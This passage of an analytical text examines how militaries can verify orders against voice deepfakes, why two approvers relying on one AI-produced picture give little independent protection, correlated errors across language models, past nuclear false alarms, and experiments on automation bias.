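These figures hold only if the forger does not try to evade the software, but a competent forger would test a fake against available detectors before sending it. The Institute for the Study of War, which tracks Russian information campaigns, expects Russian sources to keep changing their methods to defeat commercial detection software. Müller and Choong's program was right only 83.7% of the time on clips from one widely used family of speech generators, and they warn that such programs often do poorly on unfamiliar generators.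 In 2024, Barrington and colleagues noted that most detection methods worked on finished recordings and that checking a live call was still a serious technical problem.

A more basic limitation is that the software estimates how a sound was made, but the officer needs to know whether the commander gave the order. Someone can forge an order with real speech by mimicking the commander or replaying an old recording. Genuine orders may also be synthetic speech if a headquarters uses software to translate them or read them aloud. Chat and email have no voice to analyze, and evidence that AI wrote a message means little if the staff use AI to draft their messages.

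### Checking where an order came from

A better approach is to ask for something that only the real sender could supply. An order without it is unverified, however convincing it sounds. The digital signatures described earlier provide this proof for text and data, and three other methods are useful for speech and pictures.

In a *call-back*, the officer ends the conversation and contacts the supposed sender through a second channel, using a number or radio frequency the officer already had. Details supplied by the caller would only lead back to the caller. A call-back to Pacific Command would have exposed the drill call in Hawaii. It would also have been a good defense for the two companies that lost money.

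A *challenge table* is a printed grid, held by both sides, that uses the same challenge-and-response method as the president's code card. The officer names a row and column, and the caller reads back the entry. The method needs no computer, and a voice clone does not help a forger who lacks the table. Ukrinform's *Чужий у формі свого* (2026), a security guide for soldiers, recommends a simpler version, an agreed code word. But anyone who hears the word spoken over an open line can use it next time.

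*Content credentials* are signed records attached to an image, video or sound file that show which device or program produced it and how it was later edited. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Credentials would help a military staff tell altered drone footage from originals, but a genuine recording can still mislead. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian soldiers who slipped into places Russia did not control and raised flags there for the camera. From June 2026, Russian sources also posted AI-altered flag videos in large numbers. Credentials could expose the altered videos, but the videos of real flags would pass, even though both supported the same false claim of Russian control.

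Each method can fail in a war:

| Method | Under jamming | If the enemy gets the keys | In haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed message | A damaged message fails the check, and the unit may miss news that a key is no longer valid | The enemy can sign orders until someone revokes the key | Staff pass the order on by phone, without a signature |
| Call-back | The second channel may be down too | Whoever has the commander's phone answers the call | The officer uses the number in the message, or skips the call |
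| Challenge table | A few spoken characters may still get through | A captured table works until both sides replace it | The officer skips the challenge because the voice is familiar |
| Content credentials | A low-quality copy may arrive without its record | Forgeries carry a valid record | Viewers trust the picture and never open the record |

A forger can create urgency by claiming there is no time for the usual check. An army can prepare for this by making the check routine, so that an officer who challenges a general is following orders rather than insulting him. It also makes sense to keep a printed challenge table as a backup for digital signatures, because jamming that stops data may still leave a weak voice link.

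Unlike content credentials, watermarks mark artificial speech so that software can recognize it. They would work if every speech generator added them, but Barrington and colleagues point out that criminals would move to generators that did not. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a voice is real, whereas a missing credential does show that a file needs another check, provided that the army's own cameras normally add credentials.

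### Genuine orders that nobody believes

Forgeries can also do damage by making people doubt genuine orders. Müller and Choong compared their results with those of a similar game from 2021. Players' accuracy on fake clips had barely changed, falling from 72.9% to 71.2%, but their accuracy on real clips had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%, which means they called more than a third of the real recordings fake.

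Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious but no worse at hearing the flaws in artificial speech. The players do seem to have become more suspicious, but their ability to tell real speech from fake had probably declined as well, perhaps because the newer fakes were better. Greater suspicion alone should have helped them catch more of the fakes, but they called more clips fake and still caught slightly fewer.

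The size of the change is also uncertain, because players chose to take part and the genuine clips in 2026 came from newer collections. About half of the clips in the game were fake, and the players knew to look for them. An officer who expects almost every order to be genuine would be less suspicious and probably miss more forgeries.

A small study of scam calls, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), provides weaker evidence of the same problem. Its 22 participants listened to 16 clips and correctly judged whether the voice was human or AI only 37.5% of the time. For five of the eight human recordings, most listeners thought the voice was AI. The AI voices were generic and did not imitate anyone the listeners knew.

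The more headquarters a genuine order passes through, the more likely one of them is to hold it as a suspected forgery. Suppose three headquarters in turn pass orders on by voice, and each independently holds 5% of the genuine orders it receives. About 86% (0.95³) of genuine orders get through all three, so about one in seven is held along the way. An enemy could increase that share without deceiving anyone, by sending obvious forgeries that make staff more suspicious of genuine orders.

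Some people will also have reasons to call a genuine order fake. Ukrinform's *DIU interception* reports a Ukrainian intelligence claim that Russian soldiers ignored orders and avoided contact with their commanders because the assaults were almost certain to kill them. The claim comes from Russia's enemy and does not involve deepfakes. But soldiers in that position could say they thought the order was forged, and the excuse would be hard to disprove if the order came over an ordinary radio.

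A commander could use the same excuse after a strike that killed civilians, claiming that someone had cloned his voice. ExecutiveBiz's *SOC’s Shawn Roslin Highlights Deepfake Risks to National Security* uses the common name for this, the "liar's dividend". Dagens' *How AI became a weapon in Ukraine’s information war* reports that Olga Petriv, a Ukrainian specialist in AI law, warns of a "presumption of falsity" that would let people dismiss authentic evidence from the war.

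Some methods of checking an order's origin settle disputes over who gave it better than others. A correct answer from a challenge table convinces the officer who asked for it, but it does not prove to an investigator that the commander gave the order, because the officer has the same table and could have made up the exchange. A digital signature is stronger evidence, since to deny the order the commander would have to argue that someone had stolen the private key or used it without permission.

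### Holding when in doubt

Under positive control, a unit does not act on an order it cannot verify. This is usually right for a planned attack on a distant target. The target may escape during the delay, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong place, and the commander can repeat a real order through another channel.

The rule is harder to justify when a unit under attack needs help. Armed forces generally allow a unit to defend itself without a new order, so a unit that is holding can still return fire. But suppose an infantry company radios an artillery battery that enemy troops are about to overrun it and asks for fire on a nearby hill. The voice sounds right, but detection software flags the call, and the caller has lost his challenge table. The company may be destroyed if the battery waits, but if the call is forged, the battery may hit friendly troops on the hill.

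The better choice depends on the chance *p* that the call is forged and on how bad each mistake would be. If firing on a forged request is *k* times as bad as ignoring a genuine one, the battery should fire when *p* × *k* is less than 1 − *p*. If *k* is 10, it should fire when the chance of forgery is below one in eleven. After a flag from the software in the earlier example, that chance is only about one in 527, so the battery should still fire. It should hold only if the wrongful strike would be more than 526 times as bad as leaving the company without help.

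The weakness in this calculation is the value of *p*, because one in 10,000 is an average over all orders. An enemy would save forgeries for the moments when they could do the most harm, most obviously by faking an urgent call from a desperate unit. If the enemy learned that batteries fired on unverified calls, forgeries would become more common. The lost challenge table also makes the call more suspicious, though soldiers who are being overrun do lose their equipment.

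Preparation can reduce the harm caused by waiting to confirm a call for fire. Before the fighting, the company and the battery could agree on a list of targets and check that no friendly troops would be there. A forged call could then trigger only a strike that someone had already examined, although the list would go out of date as troops moved. The crew could also load and aim the guns while an officer tried a second channel, since, unlike firing, those steps can be reversed.

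Orders to stop need a different rule from orders to attack, because the enemy may want a unit to stop. The fake Zelensky told Ukrainian soldiers to put down their weapons, and a rule against attacking on unverified orders would not have protected an army that believed him. A unit about to launch a planned strike can reasonably obey an unverified order to stop and then check it, because a short pause usually does less harm than a mistaken attack. Obeying a forged ceasefire could be fatal for a unit under attack, so the unit should keep defending itself until it has verified the order.

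## When two approvers share one source of information

An army can verify every order, require two competent officers to approve each strike and still attack the wrong place, because both officers may rely on the same false report. In the earlier bridge example, a second approver looking at the commander's map would also have seen buses marked as tanks.

The argument that a second approval is worth little in such a case has four steps:

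1. A two-person rule reduces errors because the two people err independently.
2. They err independently only if they have separate grounds for their judgments.
3. When both rely on one picture of events produced by AI, they no longer have separate grounds.
4. The second approval therefore adds little protection against errors in that picture.

The conclusion covers only errors in the picture, so the second officer can still catch a colleague who mistypes a grid reference or wants to attack without authority. The first three steps also have exceptions. Two people can usefully check each other even if their errors are partly correlated, people who read the same report can bring different knowledge to it, and an AI-produced picture doesn't have to replace every other source.

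### Why adding approvers reaches a limit

Suppose an approver working alone wrongly consents to 5% of the strikes that should not go ahead. Two approvers who err independently would both consent to 0.25% of them (0.05 × 0.05). Now suppose both see the same AI-produced picture, which is false 1% of the time, and that in 90% of those cases, everyone who sees it believes it. The picture is then both false and convincing with probability 0.009. The rest of the time, the approvers err independently at their usual rate, so the chance that all of *n* approvers wrongly consent is 0.009 + 0.991 × 0.05ⁿ.

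| Approvers | If all errors are independent | With the shared picture |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5.86% |
| Two | 0.25% | 1.15% |
| Three | 0.0125% | 0.91% |
| Four | 0.0006% | 0.90% |

The second approver is still worth having, because adding one cuts wrongful approvals by about four-fifths. But more than three-quarters of the rest come from the false picture, and a third approver would prevent almost none of these. The rate of wrongful approvals cannot fall below 0.9%, however many approvers are added.

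The percentages are invented, but the limit exists whatever their values. Jones (2025), in a NASA presentation titled *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, states the same rule for machines, that redundancy cannot lower the chance of failure below the chance of a failure that affects every unit. Jones estimates that such failures are typically a tenth of all failures. In the example, the false picture accounts for about 15% of a lone approver's errors (0.009 ÷ 0.0586), so the assumption is not wildly pessimistic, though officers may differ from equipment.

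The harshest assumption is that a convincing picture fools everyone. If each approver instead had a separate 10% chance of seeing through any false picture, the limit would disappear, but each added approver would reduce wrongful consent only slightly. Ten approvers would still wrongly consent about 0.35% of the time (0.01 × 0.9¹⁰), more often than two approvers with independent errors.

### Programs written separately that failed together

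Engineers have tried to create independence by having people work apart. In N-version programming, several programmers each write a version of the same program from one specification, without consulting each other, and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar data, decided whether an object was a threat and, if so, signaled to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, then ran on a million more.

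Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. At those failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, nearly ten times as often. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. Using two universities did not prevent this. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all turned up at both. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

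The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of 241 results was wrong. Only one of those results was the launch decision and the rest were intermediate steps, so not all of the 1,255 cases were wrong launch decisions. They concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it was useless.

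Their result weakens the idea that separating two approvers is enough. Officers with the same training may get the same difficult judgment wrong even if they sit in different buildings and never speak. All 27 programs also received the same radar data, so if that data had been false, even perfect programs would have agreed on the wrong answer.

Extra checks can also do harm. Scott Sagan argued this about guards at nuclear facilities in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. He gave three reasons: an extra component can cause a failure that disables all the others, people try less hard when they expect colleagues to compensate, and organizations that feel safer take greater risks.

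He explained the first with aircraft engines, assuming that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines, for example by starting a fire. If each engine failed on 1% of flights (exaggerated here for easy arithmetic), an aircraft would crash on 1% of flights with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. An extra approver could similarly add risk by speaking first and talking the others into a mistake.

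Sagan's third reason fits the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers who worried that cold weather would keep a rubber seal from working were reassured by the backup seal, but the cold affected both. A commander might likewise approve a doubtful strike more readily because someone else must also approve it.

It is less clear how often this happens. A computer simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode failure, but it modeled a generic security system rather than observing a real one. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's arguments are only a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. The same is true of approvers, since going from one to two in the table is a large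 gain even when both share a source of information.

### What a second vendor's model buys

N-version programming was used mostly in safety-critical systems because writing the same program several times is expensive. Language models have made it cheap, and people have begun to experiment with producing many versions, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A military could apply the idea to decision support by buying models from two companies and giving one to each approver. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) ask whether the United States should require any use of AI in nuclear operations to include two AI systems with different algorithms and training data.

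*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how different such models would be. It covers 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed this way 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

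Changing vendors made little difference. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies in the first set, and about 7 points more often in the second. In the first set, accuracy mattered more than vendor. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. A military would naturally buy the two best models available, and their errors are likely to be among the most similar.

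Two companies may even be selling the same model under different names. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Multiple-choice questions are very different from radar tracks, and newer models may behave differently. The test may also exaggerate the correlation, because if the answer key is wrong on some questions, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. But given these results, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that two vendors' models are independent.

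A second model can be useful even if it isn't independent of the first, because a disagreement shows the officers that at least one model is wrong. Suppose that when the first model produces a false picture, the second is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong they agree 74% of the time. Only 37% of the first model's false pictures would then pass without a disagreement. If the officers withheld approval whenever the models disagreed, the rate of wrongful joint approval would fall from 1.15% to about 0.58%.

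Other safety systems already use disagreement this way. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when two separately written programs gave different results. Under positive control, a force can likewise respond safely to a lack of agreement by holding. But a red light only delays trains, while a force that holds whenever its models disagree may fail to carry out a valid order. An enemy who could make the models disagree could stop the force from acting at all.

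### What exposed three false alarms

On November 9, 1979, test data simulating a mass missile attack got into NORAD's live warning system. Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the attack appeared at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon's command center and its alternate command center, so it didn't look like a local fault. Missile crews went on higher alert, bomber crews went to their planes and at least ten fighters took off. The agreement between the four command posts was very little evidence of a real attack, because they were all displaying the same false data.

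Satellites provided the independent check. About six minutes after the warning, their data had not confirmed any missiles, and the leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. NORAD later built a separate facility for software tests so that test data would no longer run on the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

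The second failure came on June 3, 1980, when SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews still started their engines. Hart and Goldwater's (1980) report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced the fault to a chip in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and it produced another false warning.

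Officers at the command posts had three reasons to disbelieve the display. Data directly from the sensors showed no missiles, the reported launches made no sense as an attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. They had the last two reasons only because the chip had failed so crudely. If a fault had sent every command post the same plausible attack, the direct sensor data would have been their only reason for doubt, as in 1979.

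SAC could make that comparison because satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD. Data from the other sensors went only to NORAD, which analyzed it and passed on the results. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. After the failures, SAC changed the instructions to require the officer, under most conditions, to compare the direct data with NORAD's.

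The third alarm is the Soviet one that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983. Depp and Scharre give two reasons for his doubt: the system reported suspiciously few missiles, and early-warning radars had not detected them. The radars were a separate source, but his expectation that a real attack would be larger came from his own knowledge. So two people looking at one screen can have partly separate grounds for their decisions, as long as they know different things and feel free to act on what they know. But Petrov's reasons were not conclusive. A small attack was possible, and radars detect missiles later than satellites do, so the lack of a radar detection in the first minutes was weak evidence against an attack.

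Hart and Goldwater concluded that the American false alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because experienced people had correctly judged the false data. In 1985 testimony, however, GAO said the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, since starting a bomber's engines is far short of attacking but is still a reaction to an attack that did not exist. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, notes that none of the false alarms of the past 50 years led to a loss. That record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that people would catch an error that also appears in the data they use to check it.

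### Two kinds of sensor and the software that joins them

The American rule of confirming an attack with both infrared satellites and radars is meant to keep approvers from relying on one source of information. It helps because the two kinds of sensor fail in different ways. According to Hart and Goldwater, natural events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a missile to an infrared satellite, but they give a radar nothing to track. In October 1979 a radar mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile, but there was no launch heat for an infrared satellite to detect.

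Adding a second, independent kind of sensor is much better than adding a second satellite of the same type, which the same natural event could fool. But it protects only against errors in the sensors. In 1979, test data entered NORAD's computers after the point where sensor data arrived, and the chip that failed in 1980 was even further along. In both cases, having two working, independent kinds of sensor did not prevent a false warning. The sensors helped only because people could look at their data separately.

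AI could remove that option without anyone intending it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop technology that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data and finds connections that analysts might miss. If officers receive only the combined assessment, they are relying on a single source, even though the data come from two kinds of sensor. They might read that satellites and radars both support the warning, but be unable to tell whether the software had misinterpreted data from one because of data from the other.

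There are still good reasons to build such software. In 1979, NORAD held 78 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and more than 1,500 routine ones. Agahi describes software from the defense company Northrop Grumman meant to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI might also detect unusual readings from a faulty sensor before they cause an alarm. A program that checks one sensor for faults offers some of these benefits without creating a single source, because it leaves the other sensor's data separate.

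### Definitions that every display shares

Two approvers with separate sensors and separate models can still receive their results in the same categories. Militaries use command platforms, software that combines data from many sources, to report whether a unit is "ready" or a troop movement is a "threat". In *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, Kamien (2026) argues that contractors own many of the definitions of these terms and can change them without notice. He runs a company that sells intelligence and wargaming products to national security clients, and he discloses his business interest in the subject.

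In his example, a platform's threshold for the early signs of a crisis was set for one enemy in one region. A different enemy then starts moving its forces. An experienced analyst finds the movements worrying, but the platform shows green. Because the platform's definitions are proprietary, she cannot show her commander where they differ from her judgment. Two approvers who relied on the platform would agree that all was well. Comparing the sensors would not help them, because every sensor had worked correctly.

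Software developers may also change definitions by accident. Kamien warns that an AI coding tool might rename categories or merge thresholds to make a program more consistent, even though the labels had a military meaning. Even a small change could affect every display.

He wants the military to own the definitions, standardize them across commands and have a board approve and record every change. Approvers could then find out what "ready" meant and when its definition last changed. But if every command used the same definition, a badly chosen threshold would mislead them all at once. Having three programs define readiness in three ways is confusing, but a discrepancy between them might make someone look more closely.

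A partial solution is to show approvers what the system detected, either instead of or alongside the category it chose. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm that recognizes when a missile is being fueled. If the algorithm reports "fueling", each officer can judge what that means, whereas "preparing to launch" gives both officers the same interpretation.

Approvers may also share an outdated record. Kamien imagines a database that correctly listed a building as a military facility but was not updated when the building became an elementary school. Any number of approvers could consult that entry and agree that the building is a military facility. Kamien would give such entries an expiry date, after which someone must check them again before using them to plan a strike. Agahi cites the February 28, 2026, strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people,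 as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately checking the underlying intelligence. That check is necessary whether a person or a program retrieved the record.

### Keeping the approvers' information apart

The simplest remedy is to let at least one approver see the original data. SAC's instruction to compare two displays worked this way, and it required little new equipment because the direct feed already existed. The remedy is harder to apply when the data comes from thousands of cameras and intercepted calls, and that volume is why the military wants AI. An approver could still look at the images of one target, if he had the training to interpret them and a few minutes to do it. But original data would not expose a faulty or deceived sensor, and the software might have chosen which images to show him.

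A separate sensor would address the first of those weaknesses, but it is the most expensive remedy, and in a conventional war only one drone may be within reach of the target. Using models from different vendors costs less, but it cannot correct false data that both models receive.

A more radical option is to keep one approver off the AI feed. That person would work from original images, reports from people on the ground or a separate sensor, and would probably be less accurate. Suppose this approver errs 10% of the time, twice the assumed rate for the others, but independently of the AI feed. A pair made up of this approver and one who uses the feed would wrongly approve about 0.59% of the time (0.0586 × 0.10), roughly half the rate for two approvers who both use it. The independent approver could err up to 15% of the time and the pair would still make fewer wrongful approvals than any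 number of approvers who share the feed.

Having one approver work without AI makes a proper order more likely to fail. If, as assumed earlier, each key-holder carries out a proper order 95% of the time, 9.75% of proper orders fail. If the approver without AI sometimes had too little information to consent, and so carried out only 85% of proper orders, the failure rate would almost double, to about 19% (1 − 0.95 × 0.85). That may be acceptable for a planned attack on a building, which can wait a day, but hardly for defense against an incoming missile.

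The separation would also be hard to maintain. An approver who never opens the AI platform still relies on it if he reads an intelligence summary that the same system drafted, so the staff would have to know where each report came from. The two approvers would have to record their judgments before they spoke to each other, because otherwise the one with the more impressive display might persuade the other. If the approver without AI often caused delays, commanders would be tempted to give him access to it.

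A defender of the shared picture can reply that it should be compared with what officers had before. Commanders and their deputies have always listened to the same briefing, and human staff also make mistakes. If the old briefing was false 2% of the time and just as convincing, two approvers would have wrongly consented about 2.05% of the time. An AI-produced picture that was false half as often would lower that to 1.15%. Officers who rejected AI because it gave them a common source would then still be relying on a common source, but one that was false twice as often.

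This is a good reply where the officers already depended on one briefing, but it is much weaker where they had separate sources, as the command posts did in 1980. In the example, two independent approvers both wrongly consent 0.25% of the time. Even if AI halved each officer's own error rate to 2.5%, matching that rate would require the shared picture to fool both officers on fewer than about one occasion in 530. To check this, a military would have to test the system on hundreds of realistic cases in which a strike would be wrong, and count both how often the software produced a false picture and how often its officers believed one.

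## How people act on machine advice

Two officers are less likely to catch a false AI-produced picture of events if each readily believes it. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite available contrary evidence.

The bias takes two forms. An officer makes a *commission error* when he follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bakery that software has labeled an arms depot, even though the drone video in front of him shows people queuing for bread. He makes an *omission error* when he overlooks something the software didn't flag, such as a clinic that is visible in the video next to a correctly identified arms depot. Omission errors may be harder to prevent, because nothing prompts him to look.

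People can also make mistakes when acting on a machine's advice without being biased. The commander who attacked the buses in the earlier bridge example had no time to look at the images, so she had no usable contrary evidence. Training might help an officer who could have looked and didn't, but the commander needed more time or a better report.

### An aid that was usually right

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared students who had a computer aid with students who did not. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, steering with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. For half of them, the aid announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be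 wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they could have spotted each mistake by glancing at the gauges or map. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

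The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. The gain came from the events the aid handled correctly. An army that measured only overall accuracy would adopt such an aid, and might be right to, but it would lose much of the human check on the aid's failures.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still followed it when it was wrong, so asking officers how much they trust a system is a poor way to find out whether they would catch its mistakes. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

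### Testing a second person

Skitka's next experiment, reported in *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), tested whether a second person reduces the bias. This time 48 students flew the simulator alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The copilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and map, and also had 75 multiplication problems that stood in for a real copilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

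Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs showed no statistically significant advantage over individuals on either kind of error.

Those averages are far worse than independent checking would produce. If a lone student follows a wrong instruction 54% of the time (3.25 ÷ 6), two independent students would both follow it about 29% of the time (0.54 × 0.54). A pair would then follow about 1.8 wrong instructions out of six, provided that a student who noticed a mistake told the other. Given how much the scores varied, a comparison of 48 pairs with 48 individuals would very probably have detected an improvement that large, but it could easily have missed one of half an error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the students were not independent checks on each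 other, and weaker evidence that the second student added nothing.

Skitka discusses research suggesting that working with others could improve or worsen performance. People often try harder at familiar tasks when others are present, but they also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility. In one earlier study, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching for brief flashes on a screen.

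The pairs also differed from officers under a two-person rule, because the copilot was busy with arithmetic and could not block the pilot's action. The experiment is a fair test of a deputy who glances at the commander's screen between other jobs, but a weaker test of an approver who must examine the evidence and reach a separate judgment.

A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center found automation bias among professional pilots flying in crews of two. Since no pilots flew alone for comparison, the study shows that the bias can persist in a trained crew, but not whether working in a crew reduced it.

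### Warnings, prompts and accountability

The experiment with pairs also compared three kinds of training. One group of students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

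Telling students that they must check made no significant difference, and neither did the prompt. Students who learned about the bias followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by those with the ordinary training. They still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. Learning about the bias had no effect on omission errors.

The result is discouraging for military targeting, where failing to notice something the software missed can kill civilians. An approver who has learned to question the software's labels may get better at noticing that a building labeled a depot is a bakery, but no better at noticing a clinic the software didn't label. On-screen reminders may do little to help, since people can dismiss them without checking anything. The employee who sent the false missile alert in Hawaii had to click "yes" to confirm it.

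The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully. *Check the box!*, an article about AI in hiring, describes another flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias. Perhaps the results differ because people don't always take an assigned responsibility to heart.

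Some of the pilots also remembered seeing evidence that was never there. An officer who sincerely says he checked the video before approving a strike may be mistaken in the same way. A log of what he opened, and for how long, would be more reliable than his memory, though it could not show that he understood what he saw.

### Knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 10 seconds, or 7 in some rounds, to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then saw a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct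 and whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still being tested.

People with the least AI background (a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience) had a predicted 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while experts are more aware of its limits.

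The curve shows how much people rely on AI, not how often it misleads them, because it counts switches from wrong answers to correct ones as well as the reverse. Many participants also had good reason to follow a well-tested adviser, since they did little better than guessing on their own. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, and guessing would have produced 2.5.

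A more recent experiment gave the same task to future officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the civilians in 11.6%. (In the paper's summary tables the rates are 14% and 23%, which leaves a similar gap.)

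The cadets also paid more attention to what they had been told about the adviser's reliability. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had been tested extensively, but only 4.6% when it was still being tested. The civilians changed their answers about as often in both cases. The cadets treated AI and human advisers much the same, which seems right if the two have been tested equally well.

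Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in military decisions and AI may explain the cadets' caution, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Other explanations are also plausible. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had less need for advice of any kind. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because identifying an aircraft by its shape requires no knowledge of technology. Their argument applies well to the identification task but less well to how people respond to advice from an AI.

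The two experiments are a reason for a military to prefer approvers who know a lot about AI over those who know a little. They don't show how much such people would gain from working in pairs, because every participant worked alone.

### How newer systems change the problem

The students in Skitka's simulator could check the computer's advice against gauges that were always right, but an officer using a modern decision-support system rarely has such a reliable source. The intercepted calls, images and reports that might contradict the system can also be wrong, so checking its advice takes more effort and may still leave him unsure.

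In the aircraft experiments, the advice was a single judgment, friend or enemy. A language model can also argue fluently for its judgment and summarize the evidence an officer would need to question that judgment. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors now often look plausible, and they cite research showing that some explanations make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people with little AI background. According to the same research, the best designs make people engage with the advice and verify it independently. For example, an interface could withhold the system's label until the officer has recorded what he sees in the image.

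More accurate systems may also be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Lyell and Coiera, who concluded that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If an officer catches half the errors of a system that is wrong in 10% of cases, but only a tenth of the errors of a system that is wrong in 2%, then he misses errors in 5% of cases with the first system and 1.8% with the second.

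| System | Wrong advice | Errors the officer catches | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 10% | Half | 5% |
| More accurate | 2% | One in ten | 1.8% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a force could make fewer mistakes while human approval becomes less useful. A commander would be right to choose the more accurate system. But if an enemy then found a way to deceive it, the officer would struggle to notice after growing used to a system that was nearly always right.

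### Two opposite mistakes in air defense

An officer who approves the wrong target may kill people, so he might be more careful than students in an experiment, who risk nothing by ignoring a gauge. Wartime cases have real stakes, but nobody can rerun a battle without the software to see whether people would have made the same mistake.

In 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, US Army Patriot air-defense systems shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn report that three people died and attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friends from enemies. Established practice also favored the automated settings. Depp and Scharre note that humans were in the loop both times but did not fully understand the system or effectively control it.

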